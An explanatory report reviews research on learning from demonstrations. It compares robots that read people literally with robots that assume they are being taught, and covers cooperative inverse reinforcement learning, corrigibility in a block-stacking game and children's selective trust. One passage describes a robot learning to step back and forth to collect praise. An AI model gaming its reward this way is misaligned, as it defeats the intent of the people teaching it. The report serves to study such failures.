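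A teacher who wants to show X should therefore go left first, but the model predicts only a mild preference, because arriving at X reveals the goal by either route. If she chooses between these two routes, she goes left first 52% of the time with α at 1 and 69% of the time with α at 10. The model also predicts that when extra steps carry almost no penalty, teachers will sometimes go back and repeat a move that points clearly to one goal.

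### Showing where a goal is

Ho and colleagues tested these predictions on 60 adults recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and excluded one because of missing data. The grid had three goals, marked with symbols, and the researchers told everyone which goal held the reward. They paid one group for reaching it. They asked the other group to show a partner where it was, and said the bonus would depend on how well the partner did.

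The goal "&" was above and to the right of the start. Someone who went right first looked for longer as if they were heading for another goal, "#", so the researchers counted going up first as showing. They defined a similar revealing approach for a third goal, "%", and scored each person out of three for each of these two goals. People who were showing averaged 1.82, and people who were doing averaged 1.05. The published order of trials lists "&" only twice, so the maximum score for that goal may have been two, but this would affect both groups equally.

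The showing group also swerved more often on the way to "#", in 0.83 trials per person compared with 0.26. The model does not predict this, so people may signal a goal in ways that the model leaves out.

### Showing which tiles are safe

A preference that applies in other settings is harder to convey than a goal, which is easy to recognise when someone walks into it. So Ho and colleagues next asked people to demonstrate which colours of tile were safe. They recruited 60 more adults and analysed data from 58. Each person moved across a grid to a yellow tile worth 10 points. White tiles carried no penalty. Orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe, also with no penalty, or dangerous, with a 2-point penalty, which made eight possible combinations.

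Everyone practised first, then completed a round for each combination, knowing which colours were safe. Half were told only to do the task. The other half knew that someone else would watch their moves and apply the lessons to a different grid.

| Behaviour | Showing | Doing |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of coloured tiles visited (entropy) | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Share of visits that were to coloured tiles, after the first one | 87% | 82% |
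| Times they returned to a square | 1.38 | 0.10 |

Entropy is higher when people visit more colours and spread their visits more evenly among them. People who were showing made detours across several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when white ones were available, and moved back and forth between safe tiles of different colours. They earned as many points as people who were not showing, because extra steps did not lose them points.

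The researchers then gave both sets of paths to a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm. It recovered the true rewards better from the paths of people who were teaching, even though it treated every path as coming from someone who was just doing the task.

A small example shows how such a learner can benefit. Suppose an orange tile and a white tile lie on equally good routes, and λ is 1. If orange is safe, someone doing the task will step on it half the time. If it costs 2 points, she will step on it only 12% of the time. A learner with no prior opinion should therefore put the probability that orange is safe at 0.81 after seeing her choose orange once, and 0.95 after seeing it twice. But if she chooses white the first time, the probability falls from 0.5 to 0.36, even though orange is safe. Someone who is showing can step on orange deliberately so that the learner sees it.

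Engineers could therefore get better data without changing the algorithm, by asking people to show how to do a task rather than just do it. How much this helps depends on the algorithm, because a policy trained by behavioral cloning would also copy the detours and loops in the demonstrations.

### When showing is costly

Teaching usually costs time or effort, and a teacher has to decide how much to spend. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018), in *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, model this with a demonstrator who values each action by two things at once:

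value now = task reward + κ × increase in the observer's belief in the truth

κ is the weight the demonstrator gives to teaching. If κ is 20, a detour that loses 1 point is worth taking when it raises the observer's belief by more than 0.05. The demonstrator also plans ahead, so an action can be worthwhile because it leads to a more informative one.

In *Communication in Action*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020) tested whether people would give up points to teach. Eighty adults crossed grids to a goal worth 50 points, losing 1 point for each step and 10 for each red tile. Green tiles could make the player jump two squares instead of one. Strong green tiles did this three-quarters of the time and weak ones a quarter of the time, and the strength varied between rounds. The 41 people in the showing group had to convey whether the green tiles were strong or weak.

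They jumped more often than the 39 adults in the doing group, by about 0.7 jumps per round, and a larger share of their jumps risked a landing on red. Trying to jump over a red tile shows that the player expects the green tile to be strong, even if the jump fails. An observer who only counted successes and failures would miss this. Of the two versions of the model that the researchers compared, only the one in which the teacher expected observers to work out her intentions predicted the additional risky jumps. The adults seemed to rely on their partners to see the intention behind a failure, as Meltzoff's toddlers did with the dumbbell.

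### Whether it helps to know that someone is teaching

A literal learner assumes the demonstrator is just doing the task. A pragmatic learner assumes she is showing how to do it, so it also considers why she chose this path over others she could have used to teach. If pragmatic interpretation is powerful, observers should learn more when they know the demonstrator is trying to teach them.

Ho and colleagues tested this by showing new adults the 464 recorded paths from the coloured-tile experiment. Each observer watched one path and judged which colours were safe. Some were told that their partner knew they were watching and was trying to show them. In *Communication in Action*, another 320 adults watched the recordings with green tiles and judged whether the tiles were strong or weak.

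| What differed | Odds of a correct answer, coloured tiles | Odds of a correct answer, green tiles |
|---|---|---|
| The demonstrator was showing instead of doing | 1.5 times as high | More than twice as high |
| The observer knew the demonstrator was trying to teach | 1.14 times as high | No reliable difference |

Most of the benefit came from what the teachers did rather than what the observers were told. With the coloured tiles, the instruction to observers raised their confidence by 3.6 points out of 100, about as much as watching someone who really meant to teach (3.3 points), but it improved their accuracy much less.

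Observers who received no such instruction might still have recognised teaching when someone looped back over the same tiles, which would shrink the measured effect. Ho and colleagues add that the green-tile task had only two possible answers and that the paths were informative enough to leave little room for interpretation.

Some researchers argue that, in some experiments, what children learn from a demonstration depends on how they interpret it. In a 2012 study by Butler and Markman, an adult called a wooden block a "blicket". While tidying up, she either dropped it on some paper clips and said "Oops!", placed it on them deliberately without addressing the child, or said "Look, watch this" before placing it there. Each time, the clips stuck to the block. The children then received other blickets that were not magnetic. Four-year-olds tried hardest to pick up clips with them after hearing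 "Look, watch this", and there was no detectable difference between the other two conditions. Three-year-olds did not show this pattern.

A model reproduces the four-year-olds' results if it assumes that only the children who were addressed interpret the action as showing them something. A literal learner sees placing the block on the clips as an untidy way to put it away, while a pragmatic learner concludes that the adult must have done it to reveal something about blickets. However, "Look, watch this" also directs a child's attention, which might help explain the results, and the researchers fitted the model to results that were already known.

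In the child studies, the adults were experimenters following a script. The people who chose how to demonstrate something were adults moving a dot around a grid for other adults. The grid experiments are good evidence that adults change their behaviour to teach, but they did not measure how parents demonstrate things to children or how well children understand those demonstrations.

### A game with one shared reward

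In the grid experiments, the learner could only watch. A household robot may work beside the person it learns from, and she may have to live with its mistakes. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes this as a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward, but only the human knows the reward function. The robot starts with a range of possible reward functions and updates how likely it considers each one as it watches her act.

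In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, though the rules require neither, because the robot can get more reward for both of them once it knows what she wants. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning leaves out this incentive because it assumes that she acts as if the robot were not there. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that making coffee efficiently while a robot watches is a poor way to teach it. A good lesson might include where the spare coffee is kept and what to do if someone leaves the pot on the hot plate.

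One of their examples shows why performing a task expertly can be the wrong way to teach it. A human makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each while a robot watches. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose that each paperclip is worth 0.48 to the human and each staple 0.52. The two values add up to 1, and the robot at first considers every possible split equally likely.

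If she acts as an expert, she makes two staples, worth 1.04 to her. The robot infers only that she prefers staples, estimates their average value at 0.75 each, and makes 90 of them, which are worth 46.8 to her. If she instead makes one of each item, worth 1.00, a robot that expects expert behaviour will infer that she values the two equally and make 50 of each, worth 50 in total. She loses 0.04 in the demonstration but gains 3.2 from what the robot makes. This works even if the robot has no notion of teaching, because she has adapted her behaviour to the way it learns.

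Finding the best pair of strategies is much harder in larger games. The robot needs to remember only its current belief about the reward, which simplifies the calculation, but the players must still plan over every belief the robot might come to hold.

### Robots that expect to be taught

A pragmatic robot also considers that the human may be choosing her actions for its benefit. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, simulated this in a kitchen where the human wants soup but the robot initially thinks she wants salad. At one point she waits instead of chopping the spinach. A pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted salad would have used that turn to add spinach, so she must want soup, and it finishes the right meal. A literal robot that sees the same actions fails to work out what she wants and does not finish the right meal.

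The researchers then simulated a game with four recipes. They measured the human's consistency as the inverse of λ, which the table converts to λ.

| Noise in the human's choices | Literal robot, human acts as if alone | Pragmatic robot, human acts to inform it |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| λ = 0.4 | 38% | 70% |
| λ = 0.2 | 46% | 97% |
| No noise | 71% | 100% |

The percentages are the chances of cooking the right recipe. The robot began with all four recipes equally likely, so 29% is hardly better than a guess. The gain is large only when the human is fairly consistent. The human's behaviour also differs between the columns, so we can't tell from the table how much of the gain came from the robot's interpretation and how much from her teaching. The simulated human also always followed the model that the robot assumed. *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal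 Environments* (2022) also pairs a teacher who picks revealing demonstrations with a learner that expects them, in tasks with many possible goals.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) proves that a literal robot can be impossible to correct, at least in the short term, in situations where a pragmatic robot can be corrected. In the paper's example, a human and a robot take turns adding blocks to a stack of two. Shape A needs two more blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top, in either order.

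Suppose the human wants A, but the robot gives A a probability of only 0.1. She puts a block at the side. The literal robot assumes that someone who wants A always does this and someone who wants B does it half the time, so its probability for A rises only to 0.18. It puts its own block on top and completes B. If she puts her block on top instead, the robot adds one at the side and also completes B. Whenever the robot's initial probability for A is below one third, no move will get her A.

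The pragmatic robot works out what a human who wanted B would do if she knew how a literal robot interprets moves. She would put her block on top, because that leaves no doubt that she wants B. So the robot infers A from a block at the side. If the human chooses perfectly, the robot assigns A a probability of 1 after one move, however low the probability was before.

Choosing perfectly is hard. A human who wants B loses very little by starting at the side, so a slightly careless one will often do it. Suppose, in the same example, that the noise in the literal robot she imagines is set at 1. A block at the side then raises the pragmatic robot's probability for A from 0.1 to 0.14 if the human's λ is 1, to 0.48 if it is 0.1, and to 0.86 if it is 0.05. Only in the last case would the robot build the right shape. Neither this study nor the kitchen simulation involved people, so neither shows that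 real users are consistent enough for a pragmatic robot to help them.

### Teaching a robot

The demonstrators in the grid experiments thought they were teaching another person. They might demonstrate differently to a robot, particularly if they misunderstand how it learns.

Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Can You See How I Learn?*, asked 34 adults to watch videos of a cleaning robot and a robot arm learning by trial and error, and to imagine being their teacher. The observers could tell roughly how far the robots had progressed, but they explained the progress in human terms, such as wanting to be accurate or knowing that furniture is dangerous. Only eight of their 1,105 statements explicitly mentioned machine learning, although everyone had just read an introduction to it. The questionnaire encouraged explanations like these by asking about the robot's goals and knowledge. But in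 earlier interviews with nine people, which did not ask about goals directly, one person thought that a simulated character wanted to reach the exit "as safely as possible", although its reward did not include safety. A teacher who made this mistake might never think to demonstrate caution.

People also misjudge what a robot will do with praise. Hilpert and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Ho and others in which people used rewards to signal that the learner was on the right track, while the learning algorithm treated rewards as something to collect. If a teacher praises a robot for each step towards the door, for example, the robot may learn to step back and forth to earn more praise, whereas a child or a colleague would understand the feedback.

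Demonstrators may not adjust much to what the learner can perceive. In *Show or Tell?* (2020), adults taught other adults by demonstration or by written chat, and some learners could not see an important part of what the teacher saw. Teachers who wrote used very different language for those learners, while teachers who demonstrated used much the same strategies for everyone. This made demonstration more robust, but it suggests that someone demonstrating to a robot with a poor camera may not compensate for what the camera misses.

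A teacher's idea of what the robot knows can also go out of date. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (Mirenzi and Admoni, 2027) describes a household where one person teaches a robot to place the cutlery and another later teaches it where the mug goes. The first person, not knowing this, then teaches the mug again. In simulations with four teachers taking turns, such gaps in knowledge raised the number of lessons needed for each feature of the task from about 0.8 to 1.1. Even these ill-informed teachers did better than a robot that chose its own questions, which needed about 1.6.

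They then tested 101 adults, who taught a simulated robot to arrange a fork, a knife and a cup around a plate. For each lesson, a participant built a better and a worse arrangement. A simulated second teacher gave half the lessons, which the participant could not see. In some rounds, the robot first showed the participant either a summary of what it had learned or the part that would best correct the participant's likely mistake about its learning.

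With the corrections, the robot ended up slightly closer to the right arrangement than with no information (by 0.30 standard deviations) or with summaries (by 0.24). The participants' own lessons also removed more of the robot's error when participants received corrections than when they received nothing, but not reliably more than when they received summaries. The study shows that a robot can help people teach it by revealing what it knows, but it did not test whether the robot should interpret their lessons pragmatically.

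A robot can also tell people what it doesn't know. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), people guided a robot by hand as it moved a mug. In one condition the robot only asked for a demonstration, in another it first performed the movement its own way, and in a third it named the part of the task it did not understand, such as how to behave near a laptop. The researchers asked people to focus the demonstration as closely as they could on that part. This differs from asking people to show how to move the mug, and a movement that meets the request could be a strange way to carry coffee.

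Researchers who want to know whether a robot's guidance makes people better teachers have to measure the quality of the teaching separately from how the lesson feels to the teacher. *Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations* (2025) measures teaching quality by training policies on demonstrations people gave before and after a robot guided them, then comparing how often the policies succeed. It also records the number of failed attempts and the time people spend demonstrating.

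Even a skilled teacher's demonstrations can leave the reward partly undetermined if they all take place in one environment. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) extends this point to other kinds of feedback, such as comparisons and corrections, even in unlimited amounts. The paper's teaching algorithm therefore chooses the environments before the feedback, and its simulated learners made less serious mistakes in new environments than learners whose lessons were spread uniformly. The adults in the grid experiments could not choose the grid they demonstrated in. Someone teaching a robot at home will usually demonstrate in whichever room the robot is in, so the robot may have to ask for another demonstration somewhere else.

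## When the learner misjudges whether it is being taught

The pragmatic robots in the kitchen and block-building examples correctly assumed that the person was choosing her actions to inform them. A robot in someone's home can't be sure of that, because its owner may teach it one day and ignore it the next. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked which error does more damage: mistaking someone who is only doing a task for a teacher, or mistaking a teacher for someone who is only doing a task. Their "pedagogic robot" is what this report calls a pragmatic learner.

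### Grass or pavement

In the paper's example, a robot knows that people may walk on the pavement and has to work out from watching a person walk whether the grass is open too. If the grass is off limits, everyone takes the pavement. If it is open, a person who only wants to get across takes each route half the time. A person who is showing the robot where walking is allowed always takes the grass, because only that would reveal that it is open.

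Suppose the robot thinks the grass is equally likely to be open or off limits, and sees the person take the pavement. A literal learner gives "off limits" a probability of 2/3, by the same calculation as for the toy that might also light up. A pragmatic learner reasons that a teacher would never take the pavement if the grass were open, so it becomes certain that the grass is off limits.

Now suppose the grass is open and the person wasn't teaching, but happened to take the pavement. The literal learner favors the wrong answer but still gives the truth a probability of 1/3. The pragmatic learner gives the truth a probability of zero, which Bayes' rule can't raise whatever evidence comes later. The opposite mistake is milder. If the grass is off limits and the person is teaching, the literal learner gives the right answer a probability of 2/3 when it could have been certain.

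The pragmatic learner is certain only because it assumes a perfect teacher. As with the toy, if it allowed for a teacher who makes a mistake one time in ten, its belief would fall to 0.91.

### The ranking and its proof

Let H0 be a person who is only doing the task and H1 a person who is teaching a literal learner. Let R0 be the literal robot and R1 the pragmatic one. U(H, R) is the payoff that a person and a robot share, such as the points they earn or how accurately the robot infers the goal. Milli and Dragan prove that

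U(H1, R1) ≥ U(H1, R0) ≥ U(H0, R0) ≥ U(H0, R1)

The proof rests on three assumptions. The person and the robot have the same payoff. Each robot responds optimally to the kind of person it expects. And a person who teaches the literal robot does at least as well with it as a person who is only doing the task. She doesn't have to teach perfectly. Each inequality then takes one step:

- U(H1, R1) ≥ U(H1, R0), because R1 is the best possible response to a teacher, so R0 can't do better with her.
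- U(H1, R0) ≥ U(H0, R0), because teaching the literal robot is no worse than just doing the task in front of it.
- U(H0, R0) ≥ U(H0, R1), because R0 is the best possible response to someone who is only doing the task.

So a literal robot with a teacher does at least as well as a pragmatic robot with someone who isn't teaching. The inequalities allow ties, although Milli and Dragan write that the pragmatic robot and the non-teacher "always do worse". For example, if a fence kept everyone off the grass, people would take the pavement whatever the rule was, so neither robot would learn anything and all four pairs would do equally well.

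To illustrate the ranking with invented scores, suppose the robot must later cross the park itself. It scores 0 if it stays on the pavement and loses 1 point if it crosses grass that is off limits. The table gives its average score when crossing open grass is worth 3 points and when it is worth 1.

| Person and robot | Open grass worth 3 | Open grass worth 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching, pragmatic robot | 1.50 | 0.50 |
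| Teaching, literal robot | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Doing, literal robot | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Doing, pragmatic robot | 0.75 | 0.25 |

When open grass is worth 3 points, the literal robot crosses the grass even after seeing someone take the pavement, but the pragmatic robot never does. The literal robot crosses because a one-third chance of gaining 3 points outweighs a two-thirds chance of losing 1.

The ranking mainly compares two mistakes that involve different people, but a designer can choose only the robot. In the column where open grass is worth 3, choosing the pragmatic robot over the literal one gains 0.50 points if the person is teaching and loses 0.25 if not. The pragmatic robot is therefore the better choice if more than a third of people teach. The ranking does guarantee that the literal robot's worse result is at least as good as the pragmatic robot's worse result. That is a good reason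 to choose the literal robot when the designer has no idea how people will behave, but a weaker one when the designer has some evidence.

### The test on human demonstrations

Milli and Dragan tested both robots on the coloured-tile paths that Ho and colleagues had collected from people who were either doing the task or showing it to an observer. Each robot observed a path and inferred which of the eight combinations of safe and dangerous colours was true. The pragmatic robot modelled the demonstrator as weighing points against the increase in the observer's belief in the true combination, using the settings that Ho and colleagues had found best matched people's behaviour.

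In simulations where people followed the models exactly, the pragmatic robot did better than the literal one with teachers, as the proof requires. With real people, the order from most to least accurate was:

1. the literal robot with people who were trying to teach
2. the pragmatic robot with people who were trying to teach
3. the literal robot with people who were only doing the task
4. the pragmatic robot with people who were only doing the task

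The literal robot with teachers was significantly more accurate than the pragmatic robot with non-teachers, which fits the proof. Surprisingly, the pragmatic robot had no advantage even with people who were trying to teach. The literal robot was slightly more accurate with them, but the difference was not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that literal interpretation is better with teachers, only that it was at least as good in this sample.

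The proof is correct, but one of its assumptions failed. The pragmatic robot responded optimally to a model of a teacher, but the real teachers behaved differently.

### Why the pragmatic robot lost its advantage

Some of the people asked to teach may not have done so. Milli and Dragan checked whether the doing model or the teaching model better fitted each person's paths. The doing model was the better fit for 89.7% of the doing group, but the teaching model was the better fit for only 70.0% of the teaching group. When they simulated a group of teachers with this mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed.

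They also tried a model in which each person switches between teaching and doing from one step to the next. An even mixture best fitted the group as a whole, and the pragmatic robot was still 97% accurate when every simulated person behaved that way. But individuals varied widely, and accuracy again fell to 90% when each simulated person had their own mixture.

This explains only part of the result. A pragmatic robot with 90% accuracy would still have beaten the literal robot, but with real people it didn't. The teachers must also have departed from the model in ways the researchers had not identified. In the earlier experiment on showing where a goal is, people had likewise swerved in ways the teaching model did not predict.

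Giving the pragmatic robot a better model of people did not make its guesses more accurate when Milli and Dragan tried it. They used the even mixture, which predicted the teachers' paths far better than either pure model.

### Better predictions, worse inferences

A model of a person predicts well if it makes her actions probable given her goal, and it supports good inferences if it makes her goal probable given her actions. Milli and Dragan use an example with nine observations to show that the model that predicts better can support worse inferences. Their abstract example works just as well with walkers who can cross the grass, take the pavement or go round by the road.

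| Grass | What the walker did | Times observed | Probability in model 1 | Probability in model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Crossed the grass | 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Open | Took the pavement | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Off limits | Took the pavement | 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Off limits | Went round by the road | 4 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

To score the predictions, multiply the probabilities of all nine observations:

Model 1: (2/3)^6 × (1/3)^3 ≈ 0.0033

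Model 2: (2/3)^4 × (1/3)^5 ≈ 0.0008

Model 1 predicts the walkers four times as well. In fact, its probabilities match the observed frequencies exactly.

To score the inferences, start with both rules equally likely and ask how much probability each model gives to the true rule. A walker on the grass or the road reveals the rule under either model, so only the three pavement walkers matter. Model 1 gives each rule a probability of 1/2 after seeing the pavement. Model 2 gives 2/3 to "off limits" and 1/3 to "open", and the grass was off limits for two of the three walkers:

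Model 1: (1/2)^3 = 1/8 = 0.125

Model 2: (1/3) × (2/3)^2 = 4/27 ≈ 0.148

So model 2 supports better inferences even though it predicts worse. The published paper misprints model 2's score as (1/3) × (2/3)^3, or about 0.099, which would give model 1 the higher score. With the correct exponent, 2, the conclusion holds.

The example also depends on a mistaken starting belief. The grass was off limits in six of the nine observations, but the learner started by giving this a probability of 1/2. Model 2 exaggerates how often people take the pavement when the grass is off limits, which happens to offset the error. If the learner had started at 2/3, model 1 would have scored 0.148 and model 2 only 0.128. A learner with a perfect model of people and the right starting beliefs can't do better, on average, by switching to a worse model.

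No robot has a perfect model, however, and an imperfect one can predict well for reasons unrelated to the goal. Suppose people who are teaching tend to walk over tiles twice, whichever colours are safe. A model that includes this habit will predict their paths better, but the habit doesn't help a robot tell which colours are safe. A teaching model could get such habits right and still be wrong about the details that distinguish one goal from another.

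Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied when a better model of people does lead to better inferences. They prove that when actions vary continuously, a tiny error in the model can produce a very large error in the inferred reward. But the proof uses an artificial person whose behaviour differs from the model at exactly the actions the robot happened to observe. Under a condition that rules out such people, they prove a more encouraging result:

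average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average gap between actual and assumed behaviour

The gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The number c is larger when a person's choices depend more sharply on the reward. Roughly, the condition is that if an action becomes less attractive as some reward rises, it can't become more attractive again as that reward rises further. When this holds, a better model lowers the upper bound on the error, although a given improvement may not reduce the error itself. The biases that Hong and colleagues work through in detail are short-sightedness and false beliefs about what actions do, so it is unclear how well the result applies to teaching.

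A literal learner can also be badly wrong about people who aren't teaching. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a short-sighted person who heads for a nearby reward because she doesn't look far enough ahead to see a more distant one. A robot that makes the usual assumption that people's choices are noisy but far-sighted will infer that the nearby reward can't be much smaller than the distant one. In the paper's simulations, using the wrong model of a person did far more harm than the person's irrationality. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) finds that some of a robot's mistakes about which options a person had are much worse than others. In the most extreme case, the robot moves towards the opposite of the true reward. Designers who can't avoid mistakes may therefore be able to choose less harmful ones, as with literal learners.

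### Working out whether someone is teaching

A robot doesn't have to commit itself to either assumption. Losey and O'Malley (2019), in *Enabling Robots to Infer How End-Users Teach and Learn Through Human-Robot Interaction*, propose that it should infer a person's goal and her teaching strategy together:

P(goal, strategy | action) ∝ P(action | goal, strategy) × P(goal, strategy)

Suppose the robot in the park assigns equal probability to the person teaching and to her just walking. If the grass is open, she would never take the pavement when teaching and would take it half the time when just walking, which gives an average probability of 1/4. After seeing her take the pavement, the robot should assign probability 0.8 to the grass being off limits, between the literal learner's 0.67 and the pragmatic learner's 1.

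If she crosses the grass the next day, the robot learns that the grass is open and that she wasn't teaching the day before, since a teacher would have used the grass then too. It can then interpret her literally in the next park. A robot that had been certain she was teaching couldn't explain why she crossed.

Losey and O'Malley illustrate the method with a robot that sorts ten screws into short and long ones after a person points to one short screw. Some people point to the longest of the short screws, which shows the robot where the boundary lies. Others pick any short screw at random. Across 100,000 simulated users, a robot that inferred both the boundary and the user's strategy sorted more screws correctly than robots that assumed the same strategy for everyone. In another run, 90% of users pointed to the longest short screw, but the robot initially expected only half to do so. Over repeated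 rounds with the same user, it still eventually performed like a robot that knew each user's strategy from the start.

They also simulated people who gave demonstrations in a grid and favoured high-reward or low-reward squares to varying degrees. The robot that inferred this tendency lost less reward than robots that assumed either extreme. But the researchers did not test the usual literal learner, which assumes no such tendency and so falls in the middle of the range. The simulation therefore doesn't show that inferring the tendency is better than ignoring it.

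Losey and O'Malley assume that each person keeps the same strategy, though they suggest that a robot could give less weight to older evidence if strategies change. *Teaching is a Process* (2026) cites evidence that they do change. People who teach robots often depart from their preferred way of teaching, apparently to make up for how the robot learns. By the time a robot has worked out someone's strategy, the way it learns may already have led that person to change it.

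A learner can tell from the choice of examples that it is being taught. In *Pedagogical Demonstrations and Pragmatic Learning in Artificial Tutor-Learner Interactions* (2022), a simulated learner watches a tutor pick coloured balls, most of which are purple. If the tutor makes five improbable choices in a row, the learner concludes that the tutor is avoiding purple because purple balls don't help to reach any goal. This works if the tutor could easily have picked purple, but someone who couldn't reach the purple balls would produce the same sequence.

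Asking people whether they are teaching, or having them press a button when they start, may be simpler, but the robot would learn only that they intend to teach, not how they will do it. Milli and Dragan already knew whom the researchers had asked to teach, and the pragmatic robot still had no advantage with those people.

The robot should therefore treat the button as evidence. As a rough guide, suppose that the teaching model describes 70% of people who press it and 10% of people who don't, as in the tile experiment. After seeing someone take the pavement, the robot should put the probability that the grass is off limits at 0.87 if she pressed the button and 0.69 if she didn't. Eye contact should change the robot's estimate less, because people also look at robots when they aren't teaching. Ideally, the robot would ask whether it may walk on the grass, and then her teaching strategy would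 hardly matter.

### Results from other tasks

Pragmatic learners have done better in some later studies, though most of these tested a different mistake or a different kind of learner.

In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) asked 99 people to guide mushroom-picking tourists with advice in words. For each tourist, a guide chose either an instruction to pick a particular mushroom or a description, such as how much a blue mushroom was worth. Some tourists would visit only the patch in front of them, and others would go on to one or three more patches that the guide couldn't see. A literal listener took the advice at face value, while a pragmatic listener also considered why a guide with a certain number of visits in mind would have chosen it.

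| Listener | Average reward in future patches |
|---|---|
| Literal | 0.79 |
| Pragmatic, always assumed the same number of visits | 0.83 or 0.91, depending on the number |
| Pragmatic, knew the number of visits | 0.93 |
| Pragmatic, inferred the number of visits | 0.94 |

Even pragmatic listeners with a fixed and often wrong assumption about how far ahead the guide was thinking did better than the literal one. But every guide was trying to help, so this doesn't test what happens when a learner is wrong about whether it is being taught. In the simulations in *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (2022), though, a listener overgeneralised and did worse than a literal listener when it overestimated how far ahead the speaker was thinking.

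*Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* reports results for all four pairings in simulated robots that stack blocks. The table shows how often the learner correctly inferred the goal of a demonstration.

| Teacher and learner | 100 demonstrations per goal | 1,000 demonstrations per goal |
|---|---|---|
| Showing, pragmatic | 69.2% | 84.7% |
| Showing, literal | 49.6% | 80.0% |
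| Doing, literal | 30.9% | 75.3% |
| Doing, pragmatic | 61.3% | 76.0% |

With 100 demonstrations, the pragmatic learner did better with a demonstrator that wasn't teaching than the literal learner did with one that was. This doesn't contradict the ranking, because "pragmatic" has a different meaning here. This learner practises acting so that its own goals are easy to recognise, then interprets the demonstrator by comparison with its own behaviour, without assuming that anyone is teaching it. The demonstrator also confirms or rejects each guess. The results suggest that a learner can get better at recognising goals without relying on the assumption that failed in the tile experiment.

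Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply to Milli and Dragan more directly. They argue that a pragmatic robot gives people more control over the outcome even if its model of them is inaccurate. Their block-building game shows both the strength and the weakness of this argument. Suppose one person in ten wants shape A, the rest want shape B, and the robot knows this. The literal robot always builds B, so it is right 90% of the time whether or not people are teaching. The pragmatic robot is right every time if people choose their first block to inform it. But if people aren't teaching, half of those who want B start with a block at the side. The pragmatic robot takes this as a request for A, so it is right only 55% of the time.

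In that game, the pragmatic robot is right more often only if more than 78% of people are teaching, compared with a third in the park example. However, the literal robot fails everyone who wants A. If building the wrong shape for them would be dangerous, a designer might accept more frequent mistakes to get a robot they can correct.

The newest human evidence comes from *Pragmatic Reasoning in Design* (Ying, Van Uitert and colleagues, 2026), in which 60 people placed identical keys on trays to help someone else work out which door each key opened. A pragmatic model, in which the designer considers how the user will interpret the placement, correlated with their choices at 0.95, while a model based only on walking distance correlated at 0.32. In one room, some people still placed the key as the distance model predicts. Another 50 people then judged which doors the keys opened. The pragmatic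 model correlated with their judgements at 0.95 and a literal model at 0.91.

This is strong evidence that people design with a user in mind, but weaker evidence about whether a robot should expect them to. Ying and colleagues showed the users only the most common placement for each room, which removed the individual differences that reduced the pragmatic robot's accuracy in the tile simulations. The correlations also measure how well a model predicts what users think, not how often it identifies the right door.

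### How far the tile result reaches

Milli and Dragan's human experiment used one kind of grid, eight possible answers, about 60 people and one model of teaching. Its pragmatic robot treated everyone as a teacher. A robot that used a different model, or assigned that model less probability, might have done better. The experiment is therefore weak evidence for preferring literal learners in general.

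The evidence better supports the narrower rule that a robot shouldn't draw near-certain conclusions from what a person didn't do until its designers have checked that real teachers would have done it. Where they can't check, a literal learner is a sensible default because it can still benefit from good teaching, as it did in the experiment by Ho and colleagues.

In a stronger test, researchers would ask people to teach a physical robot on some occasions and ignore it on others. They could then give the same recordings to a literal learner, a pragmatic learner and one that infers whether the person is teaching, and count how often each identifies the right goal in tasks that none of the models were fitted to.

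## Deciding whom to learn from

Someone who is clearly teaching can still be a bad person to learn from. She may not know the task, or may know it but not care whether the learner gets it right. An owner who has never found the steam function on her coffee machine is a good guide to the functions she has found, while a salesman who knows the machine perfectly may not mention a leak.

Psychologists call this kind of checking epistemic vigilance. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, note that most research has been on how people judge a source's competence, and much less on how they judge its motives.

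### People who have been right before

Babies notice early who is reliable. In a study that Ishikawa and Itakura describe, eight-month-olds watched faces that looked towards a box just before an animal appeared. One face always looked at the box where the animal would appear, and another did so one time in four. The infants looked longer at the places the reliable face indicated. They could have done this just by learning which face predicted the animal, without understanding what anyone knew.

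Slightly older infants use what they have learned about a person in a new task. In one experiment, infants aged 14 to 16 months watched an adult look into a container and smile. Those who then found a toy inside later followed the adult's gaze more often than those who found nothing. In another study, an adult smiled into containers and then switched on a lamp with her forehead. Infants copied the head touch more if the containers had held toys, even though the two tasks were unrelated. Infants whose containers were empty may have judged her a poor source of information, or just lost interest in her.

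In studies of preschoolers, often one person calls a ball a ball, another calls it a cup, and the child then chooses which of them to learn a new word from. Ishikawa and Itakura cite a meta-analysis of 63 papers and 6,525 participants that found that children aged two to five can learn words selectively, though their performance varied with age and task. When accuracy and familiarity conflict, children tend to favour the person who has been accurate.

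Children also trust people they should doubt. Eighteen-month-olds are more willing to learn from an unreliable person when they are uncertain themselves. *Selective imitation on the basis of reward function similarity* (Taylor-Davies, Droop and Lucas, 2023) cites a study in which children preferred to copy adults rather than children their own age, even when those children knew more about the task.

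### Teachers who leave something out

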